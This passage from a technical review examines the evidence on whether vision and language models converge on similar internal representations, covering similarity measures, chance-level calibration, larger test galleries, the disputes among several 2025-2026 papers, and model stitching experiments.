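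Huh and colleagues also compared the language models' agreement with DINOv2 to their scores on two tests, adding newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, rose linearly with agreement. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low at first and then rose steeply as agreement increased. But larger language models tend to be better at most things, so neither correlation shows that agreement with a vision model helps a language model reason. The mathematics result also may not generalize. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) examined 21 language models with a different set of captions and found no significant correlation between agreement with a vision model and GSM8K scores, but a strong correlation (0.73) between agreement and scores on ARC Challenge,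 a test of science knowledge. This makes some sense, since knowledge about objects is more relevant to vision than arithmetic is.

In a further test, they changed only the captions. They took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarize each description at several lengths. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length, so the score depends on how much the test inputs convey as well as on the models. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), a study of 121 vision and language models, found the same with video. Using several frames and several captions per clip doubled the agreement in some cases, with no retraining.

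Only one of the 2024 experiments bears directly on the second claim, that the networks are approaching a model of the world. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colors occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the PMI of each pair to lay the colors out in three dimensions. They made similar layouts from two language models' representations of 20 color words. All the layouts looked roughly like the arrangement of colors in human perception. However, the experiment covered only 20 words in a domain with few dimensions, and they compared the layouts largely by eye.

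### Three pressures toward convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge. The first is that networks have to solve more and more tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to general-purpose models. Adding tasks cannot enlarge the set of adequate representations, because whatever is good enough for five tasks is good enough for any two. But the members of a smaller set need not resemble each other. Braun and colleagues showed that fixing a linear network's behavior completely still leaves its hidden geometry almost unconstrained. The argument therefore assumes that training selects among the adequate representations in a similar way each time. It also assumes that the tasks depend on the same facts about the world.

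If this pressure is real, networks trained on more tasks should be more alike, even when they have no tasks in common. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with small transformers that answered questions about 5,075 real cities. The models saw code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether one lies inside a triangle of others, but never saw coordinates. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently, sometimes even when only the random seed differed. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, although the pairs compared shared no tasks. The single-task models also answered accurately, so poor learning does not explain the difference.

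This is good evidence that the pressure exists, at least under favorable conditions. All the tasks were functions of the same two numbers for each city, and all the models had the same design. Tasks as different as writing poetry and recognizing tumors may have much less in common.

The second proposed pressure is capacity. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective. Small networks may be unable to produce it, and each will learn a different approximation. Larger networks can get closer to the optimum and so to each other. Convergence of this kind requires enough data, training that finds the optimum, and an optimum that is unique apart from differences like rotation. For vision and language models to converge, their very different objectives must also have similar optima, which is probably the boldest of these assumptions.

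A clear counterexample would be a series of ever larger networks that shared the same data and objective but did not become more alike. Brain studies have produced something like this. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which predict brain activity from a language model's representations. Several found that larger models predict it better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. A longer vector gives the fitted map more numbers to predict from, whatever the model has learned. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the literature as a whole favors an effect of scale.

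Some evidence also suggests that size matters less than the training objective. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model with only 109 million weights to give matching representations to two descriptions of the same scene. On the same Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, its overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. The small model had the advantage of training on text that accompanies images on the web, but a model trained on the same text to predict the next word, as ordinary language models do, reached only 0.111 after the same number of examples. These results suggest that scaling is an indirect way to make vision and language models' representations more alike. They do not refute the capacity hypothesis, which compares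 networks with the same objective, and Huh and colleagues had already written that scaling is not necessarily efficient.

The third pressure toward convergence is a preference for simple solutions. It is meant to answer the objection that larger networks could just as well diverge, since they can fit the same data in more ways. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity. Huh and colleagues add that this tendency becomes stronger with size, so larger networks should end up with fewer kinds of solution. For this to produce convergence, the simplest solutions must resemble each other internally, and training must favor simple representations as well as simple input-output functions.

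That last assumption does not always hold. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studied small networks that draw a picture by computing the color of each pixel from its position. One network that draws a symmetrical skull represents the symmetry once and uses it for both halves. Networks trained in the conventional way usually draw the same skull with two unrelated but entangled mechanisms, one for each side. Larger networks trained on richer data may avoid this.

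Even where networks favor simple solutions, their similarity may lie mainly in the simple features they represent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. It got both right on new examples, yet the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the complex one for about 5%. By RSA, this network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple property and very different from those that computed only the complex one. Networks trained on the same complex tasks even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. A high similarity score may therefore reflect a shared bias toward simple features and reveal little about the harder computations that make a model capable.

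The list of pressures may also be incomplete. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that linear networks given differently transformed versions of the same inputs can reach identical representations, up to rotation and scale. This happens because training on small random batches favors solutions with small error gradients, which all have the same geometry in this model. The effect does not depend on tasks, capacity or simplicity. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks the perfect match, although Huh and colleagues list it as a possible source of the preference for simplicity. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real models. In the proof, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* finds agreement between vision and language mainly in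 the later layers.

### Where the hypothesis may fail

Huh and colleagues discuss several limits of their proposal, including that some information is available in only one kind of data. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement rises only up to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and by the capacity of each model. This version is more plausible but harder to refute, since one can blame any low score on missing information unless there is an independent estimate of the cap.

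Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the four authors, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine. He said that Wikipedia images and their captions contain much the same information by design, but most of what people encounter is harder to translate, which is why they go to art museums instead of reading the catalog. Sound may be one example of something hard to translate into words. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) finds that language models' representations are less similar to those of audio models than to those of vision models, possibly because audio models learn patterns of pitch and rhythm that words seldom describe. The similarity is much greater for audio models fine-tuned with labels for sounds, so at least some of it comes from the categories people named in the labels.

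Specialized systems might not converge at all. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for a common representation, and each may do better with shortcuts. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied only whether 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins resemble each other. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best model, as the hypothesis predicts. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By measures of overall geometry, they were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, even though their predictions were worse. Networks can therefore also converge because they lack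 the same information, so a similarity score needs to be read together with a measure of performance.

Huh and colleagues also saw no convergence yet in robotics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. Each had a fixed vision network, which differed from model to model, followed by a trainable predictor of the same design. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks did, but they often became more alike as they learned, so their similarity did not come only from their inputs. However, the predictor attached to a ResNet never became very similar to those attached to vision transformers. It was also the worst at most of the tasks. But good performance was not enough for convergence in one maze task, where it succeeded 76% of the time,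 slightly more often than three of the four models with DINOv2, and still had the least similar representations.

The 2024 experiments also cannot rule out that the models converged because researchers build them in similar ways. AI developers often aim for humanlike reasoning, copy each other's successful designs and choose methods that run well on the available chips. All the vision and language models in the caption experiment were transformers. If engineers had settled on another design, the models might have converged on a different representation or not converged at all.

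Huh and colleagues leave open whether an overlap of 0.16 indicates strong agreement plus noise, or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. Later measurements on the Wikipedia pairs offer some comparison, although the procedures differ in details.

| Comparison | Neighbor overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|
| Images and captions paired at random | about 0.01 |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, best pair of layers (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*) | 0.143 |
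| DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B (Balestriero and LeCun) | 0.154 |
| Highest score in the 2024 experiment (Huh and colleagues) | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 and the 109-million-weight text model (Balestriero and LeCun) | 0.184 |
| Two language models (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*) | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models, best pair of layers (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*) | 0.538 |

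Even two models that receive the same inputs share only about half of their nearest neighbors, so 0.5 is a more realistic standard than 1. By that standard, 0.16 is low but not negligible. Part of the shortfall comes from Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* reports overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models when the captions are cleaner and written by people to describe the images. That is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together to match.

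## Whether the convergence survives chance baselines and larger test sets

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence on only 1,024 captioned images and took scores from the best-matching pair of layers. Four papers from 2026 disagree about how much the evidence for convergence depends on these two choices. The papers cover many of the same models, often on the same 1,024 captions, but reach different conclusions about what is converging, if anything.

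### Similarity between unrelated networks

The chance level of neighbor overlap is the average overlap when the captions are shuffled, so that each image gets a random partner. For any one item, the vision model has k nearest neighbors among the other n − 1 items. Each of the language model's k neighbors has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being one of them, so the two lists share k²/(n − 1) items on average. Dividing by k gives the chance level, k/(n − 1), which is about 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. The formula does not include the number of units in each network, so a wider network does not score higher by chance.

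With CKA, width matters a great deal. One can also compute linear CKA from the units instead of the similarity matrices. One adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, then divides by a similar quantity for each network's covariances with itself. Take two unrelated networks with d units each, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. Over a finite number of inputs, two unrelated units still correlate slightly by accident, and the square of that correlation averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs of units, so the sum is about d²/(n − 1). The divisor is about d, as long as d is much smaller than n. The expected CKA is therefore about

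d/(n − 1), or roughly d/n.

With 1,024 inputs and 64 units in each network, this approximation gives a chance level of 0.06. It becomes inaccurate for wider networks because CKA cannot exceed 1, but the chance level keeps rising. Gröger and colleagues point out that in the image and caption experiment, the ratio of width to number of inputs runs from 0.19 to 8. Larger language models are usually wider, so their raw CKA with a vision model could rise even if they had learned nothing more about the world. Gröger and colleagues also prove that when two networks share only part of their signal, CKA on a fixed set of inputs still approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

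Depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers report the highest score across all pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess grows at most in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs, so going from 288 pairs to 768 raises the bound by only about 8%. But this increase adds to the effect of width, which already raises the chance score for every pair.

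### Calibration against shuffled captions

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with what the same procedure gives on shuffled data. They first compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. Then they shuffle the items of one model, using the same shuffle at all its layers, recompute every score and again keep the highest. They repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold is the value that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, counting the real one. The calibrated score is

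(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. If the highest CKA is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. The search over layers has to be inside each shuffle, because calibrating every pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still favors deeper models.

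Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the original captions. For each measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' ranks by ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fewer vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKA with a bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
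| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is that models converge on which items are neighbors. Its proponents conclude that there is little evidence of convergence in overall geometry. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbors.

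The calibration is a clear improvement on raw scores, and the result for neighbor overlap is reassuring. The negative result is less clear-cut, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. All 204 pairs scored above chance on CKA as well as on neighbor overlap, so the vision and language models do share some overall geometry. It is uncertain whether they share more of it as the language models improve.

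Gröger and colleagues also argue that the models match in which items are neighbors but not in how close those neighbors are. They used a version of CKA that counts only very small distances, and its calibrated score was about zero. This result is hard to interpret because the raw scores were close to 1 for all models. When only very small distances count, nearly every item looks unrelated to every other in both models, which leaves little to compare.

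### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Neighbor overlap survives calibration, but Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that it measures a coarser similarity than it seems to. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the set, so two photographs of cars may be neighbors merely because the set contains few other cars. If the language model also places their captions together, the overlap shows only that both models place cars closer to other cars than to lighthouses. In a set of a million items, the vision model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that names the same make. Both neighbors are reasonable, but they are different items, so they don't add to the overlap.

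To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each query's neighbors come. They used a million captioned images from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, after removing near-duplicates. Neighbors were closer in the larger gallery. With a million items, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 for the language model OpenLLaMA.

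The overlap between these two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the remaining nearest-neighbor matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a gallery of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence.

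Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries. The drop therefore isn't just the result of larger galleries making any two networks disagree this much. This control makes the experiment persuasive. Although the two OpenLLaMA models are close relatives, DINOv2 and CLIP had different training objectives.

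The result changes if k grows with the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable, but 1% of a 15-million-item gallery is 150,000 neighbors. With a million items, the tendency of stronger language models to match vision models better disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the gallery. The trend that survived calibration is therefore real, but it concerns broad categories. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found and the "global" agreement that did not survive their calibration may both reflect the same coarse overlap.

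Video and sound gave similar results, though on smaller test sets. As the gallery grew to 100,000 items, the overlap between the models' k nearest neighbors fell when k was small and fixed. Stronger language models matched a video model only slightly better than weaker ones did, and matched an audio model no better.

Web captions may account for some of the collapse. A caption that leaves out a car's pose cannot help a language model find other cars in that pose. Two language models given the same poor caption still get the same information, so bad captions reduce agreement between vision and language models without necessarily reducing agreement between language models. An image also usually has more than one good caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image, or 12 generated images for each caption, and found that the overlap fell as they added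 more captions or images, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this result as a fault in the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

### Better captions and a coarse-to-fine comparison

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether poor captions limit the agreement between vision and language models. They had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. If missing information were the only obstacle, longer descriptions should have brought vision and language models into close agreement. Agreement rose at first, but it leveled off at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models.

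The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58% by rank-based RSA over all images. The models agree mainly on the largest components, which dominate CKA. RSA between vision and language was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest components, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Adding the smaller components also brought each model's distances closer to those of its own full representation, so these components are not just noise but consistent structure that differs between the models.

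Koepke and colleagues describe this as shared coarse structure with different fine structure, but their breakdown by class supports that description only in part. When they replaced each class by its average, leaving only differences between classes, RSA between vision and language was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, where the distinctions are finest, vision and language still reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models. The low figure of 51 to 58% is for all images together. With a thousand classes, nearly all pairs of images come from different classes, so the models disagree most about the distances between individual images from different classes. For example, they may disagree about whether one photograph of a dog is closer to a certain photograph of a sofa or to one of a bicycle. This comparison is between categories,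 but it may still depend on details that vision and language models weigh differently.

### Newer language models

The platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement with vision will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, including many released after the 2024 experiments. They fitted a line to the models in the original study, then tested how well it predicted the agreement of newer models that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest original model, on at least one benchmark. They scored these predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the newer models' average, and negative if they are worse than that.

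The trend partly continued for two measures of ability from the original work, with an R² of 0.30 for common-sense completion (HellaSwag) and 0.49 for text prediction. For mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models scored higher on these tests, but their match with DINOv2 did not improve correspondingly.

The line did even worse on models that had no extra training after the main run, with R² between −5.11 and −1.34. The poor fit is therefore unlikely to arise only because such training raises reasoning scores without changing how a model represents captions. The leveling off also appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. A better vision model of another type might still raise the ceiling, since Koepke and colleagues did not improve the language and vision models together. The earlier finding of a 0.73 correlation between agreement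 and science scores is compatible with this result, because agreement can rise from weak to strong models and still level off among the strongest.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Aristotelian conclusion for a different reason. Neighbor overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA compares all items and takes exact distances into account. If models agree by neighbor overlap but not by CKA, either difference could be responsible.

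They therefore chose the minimum spanning tree, which covers the whole set of items but ignores exact distances. An algorithm builds the tree by going through all pairs of items from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. The tree connects all n items with n − 1 links and the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

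In the earlier example of three pairs on a line, model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to car, car to truck, truck to pear, and pear to plum. Model B, which swaps the vehicles and the fruit, links cat to dog, dog to pear, pear to plum, plum to car, and car to truck. The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

Using the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration, You and colleagues found that tree overlap also rose with the language model's ability. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. However, tree overlap and neighbor overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, so they may measure nearly the same thing.

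You and colleagues then added distances back in. They multiplied each shared link, or each shared neighbor, by the weight

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's larger distances, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbor overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

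Some loss is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. These percentages are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20%. Whether that counts as close depends on how much such distances vary. More importantly, the advantage of stronger models also weakened as the comparison became stricter, for both neighbors and trees. So there is reasonable evidence that better models agree more on which items belong together, and less evidence that they agree more on the distances. The choice between near and far items mattered mainly at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where neighbor scores were still above chance for 90% of model pairs but tree scores were above chance for only 40%.

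### Tests of different strength

In the last of the four papers, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to the other three. They rank the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The strongest test is exact agreement on all distances. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies agreement on neighbors and on spanning trees, but neither of those two implies the other. Two models can therefore pass a test on neighbors and fail one on distances without contradiction.

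Their reply on tree overlap is convincing. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor. In models A and B above, the three shared links are exactly these nearest-neighbor links, while the longer links that determine the overall layout all differ. Shi and colleagues similarly found that, in real models, about 88% of the links shared by vision and language trees were nearest-neighbor links. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in at least 93% of the pairs, which is some evidence of agreement beyond immediate neighbors. But they did not clearly increase with model size, so the trend in tree overlap is weak evidence that global structure is converging.

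Gröger and colleagues suggested that neighbors might match when distances do not because different training objectives stretch distances differently while keeping neighbors in the same order. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens in an idealized model of contrastive learning, but found that real vision and language models do not fit the explanation. Allowing any order-preserving change of distances, instead of only a simple rescaling and shift, accounted for at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy between the models, because they order many pairs of items differently. In small image networks trained with the two objectives from the proof, even the neighbors differed in all 64 pairs of runs.

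### When calibration removes a trend

Shi and colleagues' most technical objection concerns the calibration of CKA. For any two fixed representations, they give the exact average CKA over all shuffles:

√(p·q) / (n − 1),

where p and q are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension is large when activations vary about equally along many directions and small when a few directions dominate. This refines the d/n rule, since a wide layer may have a low effective dimension. It also means that the chance level differs from layer to layer, whereas for neighbor overlap it is k/(n − 1) at every layer.

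When one calibrates the highest score over all layers, the threshold tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a highest score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.27, so the small model now ranks higher, even if the larger model's threshold comes from a layer outside the pair that produced its highest score.

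Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model.

| Family | Raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. However, when Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a single layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. Calibration validly tests whether the best match beats a search through shuffled data, but the difference between two calibrated maxima is a poor guide to which model is more similar.

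Their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that the trend would also fall in Pythia, but it did not clearly do so. They also expected that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the correlation fell to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in this test, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The two groups also disagree about bias-corrected CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues' argument implies that calibration should barely affect it, and in their four model families, calibration changed its correlation with model size by no more than 0.06. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with model ability from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled several families and used ability instead of size, which may explain some of the difference, but neither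 paper resolves the disagreement.

More worryingly, even the trend that survives calibration can depend on how researchers treat a few very large activations. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling every representation to the same length, and later studies mostly did the same. Shi and colleagues tried scaling without the cap, using the middle layers of BLOOMZ and subtracting the average chance score. The correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation between size and neighbor overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it is a reason to be careful with any claim that larger models are more alike.

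### A larger test set is a finer test

Shi and colleagues reply that the experiment with 15 million items changes what the test measures. With k fixed at 10, a larger gallery brings the tenth neighbor closer to the query, so the test compares the models at shorter distances. Many more items also lie close to the boundary between the tenth and eleventh neighbors, and a small difference between the models can move some of them across it. The overlap between the models' neighbor lists can therefore fall even though neither model has changed.

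They measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 human-captioned images from COCO. With k fixed at 10 neighbors, the median overlap between vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. When k grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had found. Results with 10 and 100 neighbors differed by at most 4% when the neighbors made up the same share of the set.

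This corrects the idea that overlap "collapses" with more data, which implies that the original result was an accident of a small sample. It weakens the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues much less, since they had already said that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as the test set grows. Overlap need not fall at a finer scale, and for some pairs of models it hardly does. If overlap falls to a tenth between a vision model and a language model but stays the same between two language models, then the two language models represent fine distinctions similarly, and the vision model represents them differently.

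### Models of the same kind

Almost all of this dispute is about whether vision models converge with language models, because the boldest claim of the platonic hypothesis is that the kind of input does not matter. The same papers contain strong evidence of similarity between models that receive the same kind of input, so the dispute does not show that evidence for convergence in general has weakened.

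| Comparison | Same kind of input | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap in the larger galleries (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.008 with 15 million items |
| Change in overlap from 256 to 16,384 items, where 0 is no change and −1 is the fall expected by chance (Shi and colleagues) | −0.01 for two Pythia models, −0.21 for two vision models | −0.57 |
| RSA over all ImageNet images (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.82 to 0.95 for two vision models | about 0.55 |
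| RSA within ImageNet classes (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.94 to 0.98 for two language models | 77 to 85% of the level for vision models |

The second row gives slopes on a logarithmic scale. A slope of −0.21 means that overlap between two vision models fell by more than half as the set became 64 times larger, so even models of the same kind can differ in their details. The Pythia models, which differed only in random seed, kept about 96% of their overlap.

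The last row's figure for language models is the most striking. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families descriptions of images from a single class, such as photographs of one breed of dog. The models agreed closely on which descriptions were most alike, with RSA correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The inflation that affects CKA cannot explain this, because Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of RSA stays near zero however wide the networks are.

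The test itself may explain some of this close agreement. All six models read the same words, and any competent language model will probably give similar representations to descriptions that share many words. A simple count of shared words might produce part of the ordering. The models also learned from overlapping collections of web text. Still, this is the relevant comparison for researchers who want to carry a finding from one language model to another, and the result is much more encouraging than an overlap of 0.008.

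## Model stitching and whether similar representations are used alike

Two language models can match almost perfectly in which descriptions they represent as most alike and still use that information differently in their later layers. A similarity score cannot rule this out, because it does not measure what happens after the layers it compares. Model stitching tests the later layers too, by feeding one network's representations into the second part of another and checking whether the combination still works.

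### How a stitch works

Model stitching combines two trained networks, a sender and a receiver. Researchers cut each network at some layer and connect the sender's first part to the receiver's second part with a small trainable map. They freeze the weights of both networks and train only the map, usually on the receiver's task, then measure the combined network's error on new inputs.

Let f₁(x) be the sender's representation of an input x at the cut, and g₂ the part of the receiver after the cut. The map is usually affine, so it multiplies f₁(x) by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

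penalty = min L(g₂(W f₁(x) + b)) − L(g),

where L is the average error on the task, g is the complete receiver, and the minimum runs over all choices of W and b. A penalty of 0 means that the receiver does as well with the sender's representations as with its own. The penalty is negative if it does better. The result is also easier to interpret than a CKA score, because a penalty of 3 points simply means that the combined network gets three more inputs in a hundred wrong.

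The map is necessary for the same reason that raw activations cannot be compared directly. In the earlier example of a network with its two hidden units swapped, feeding one version's activations straight into the other would produce wrong outputs, and the map would only have to swap the two activations back.

But the map must also be too weak to solve the task alone. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining the receiver's whole second part can work well even when the sender is an untrained network with random weights, so it would be a poor test. An affine map has much less freedom, although one between two layers of 512 units still has over 262,000 adjustable numbers. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested the affine map with untrained senders too, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

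### The first Franken-networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs" (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, a common design for images). The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess was wrong for 43% of ImageNet test images. The three senders had similar designs but different training data. When the networks were connected without a trained map, the error was over 99%. The table gives the error with a trained map.

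| Convolutional layers taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and places | Trained on places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task. This fits the last column, since the differences between dog breeds are of little use to a network trained only to tell kitchens from beaches. Even 65% is far better than guessing among a thousand classes.

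Two groups independently adopted model stitching in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched together image networks of the same design trained from different seeds. For the ResNet-20 design, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and the worst stitch reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Stitching worked better with wider networks.

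Bansal and colleagues found similar results for six designs trained on CIFAR-10. Stitching together networks that differed in their seeds added at most about 3 points of error at any layer, and the result was similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. On ImageNet, they stitched networks trained without labels into one trained with labels, and error rose by at most 5 points. They conjectured that almost any two networks produced by the same ordinary training procedure can be stitched at all layers.

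CKA and stitching results sometimes differed. For a pair of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and one mostly without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage of stitching. Adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can leave them out.

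Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score like CKA cannot. Bansal and colleagues stitched the first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, and the combined network was more accurate than the second network alone. Layers from wide networks likewise improved narrow ones, but not the reverse. They take this as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representation. It could also mean that the better network's first layers already separate the classes more fully, and that the receiving network needs only that separation.

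### Stitching through shared anchors

Moschella and colleagues showed in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) that stitching is possible without a trained map. They choose a set of anchors, which are inputs that both networks process, and describe every other input by its similarity to them:

r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), … , cos(f(x), f(aₖ))),

where a₁ to aₖ are the anchors and cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. As *Relative Representations* (2024) explains, rotating, reflecting or rescaling a network's representations leaves this list unchanged. If two networks differ only in such ways, they give every input the same list. One can then train a classifier on the lists from one network and use it directly on the lists from the other.

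According to the summary in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method worked between networks with different seeds, between networks with different designs, and between languages when pairs of corresponding texts were used as anchors.

Each list is in effect one row of a similarity matrix. The method's success is therefore direct evidence that the relations RSA and CKA measure are sometimes enough for a later stage to work. The method also trains no map on the second network, so training can't adjust that network's representations to fit the classifier. However, the classifier has to be trained on such lists, so the method doesn't test whether two existing networks use their representations in the same way.

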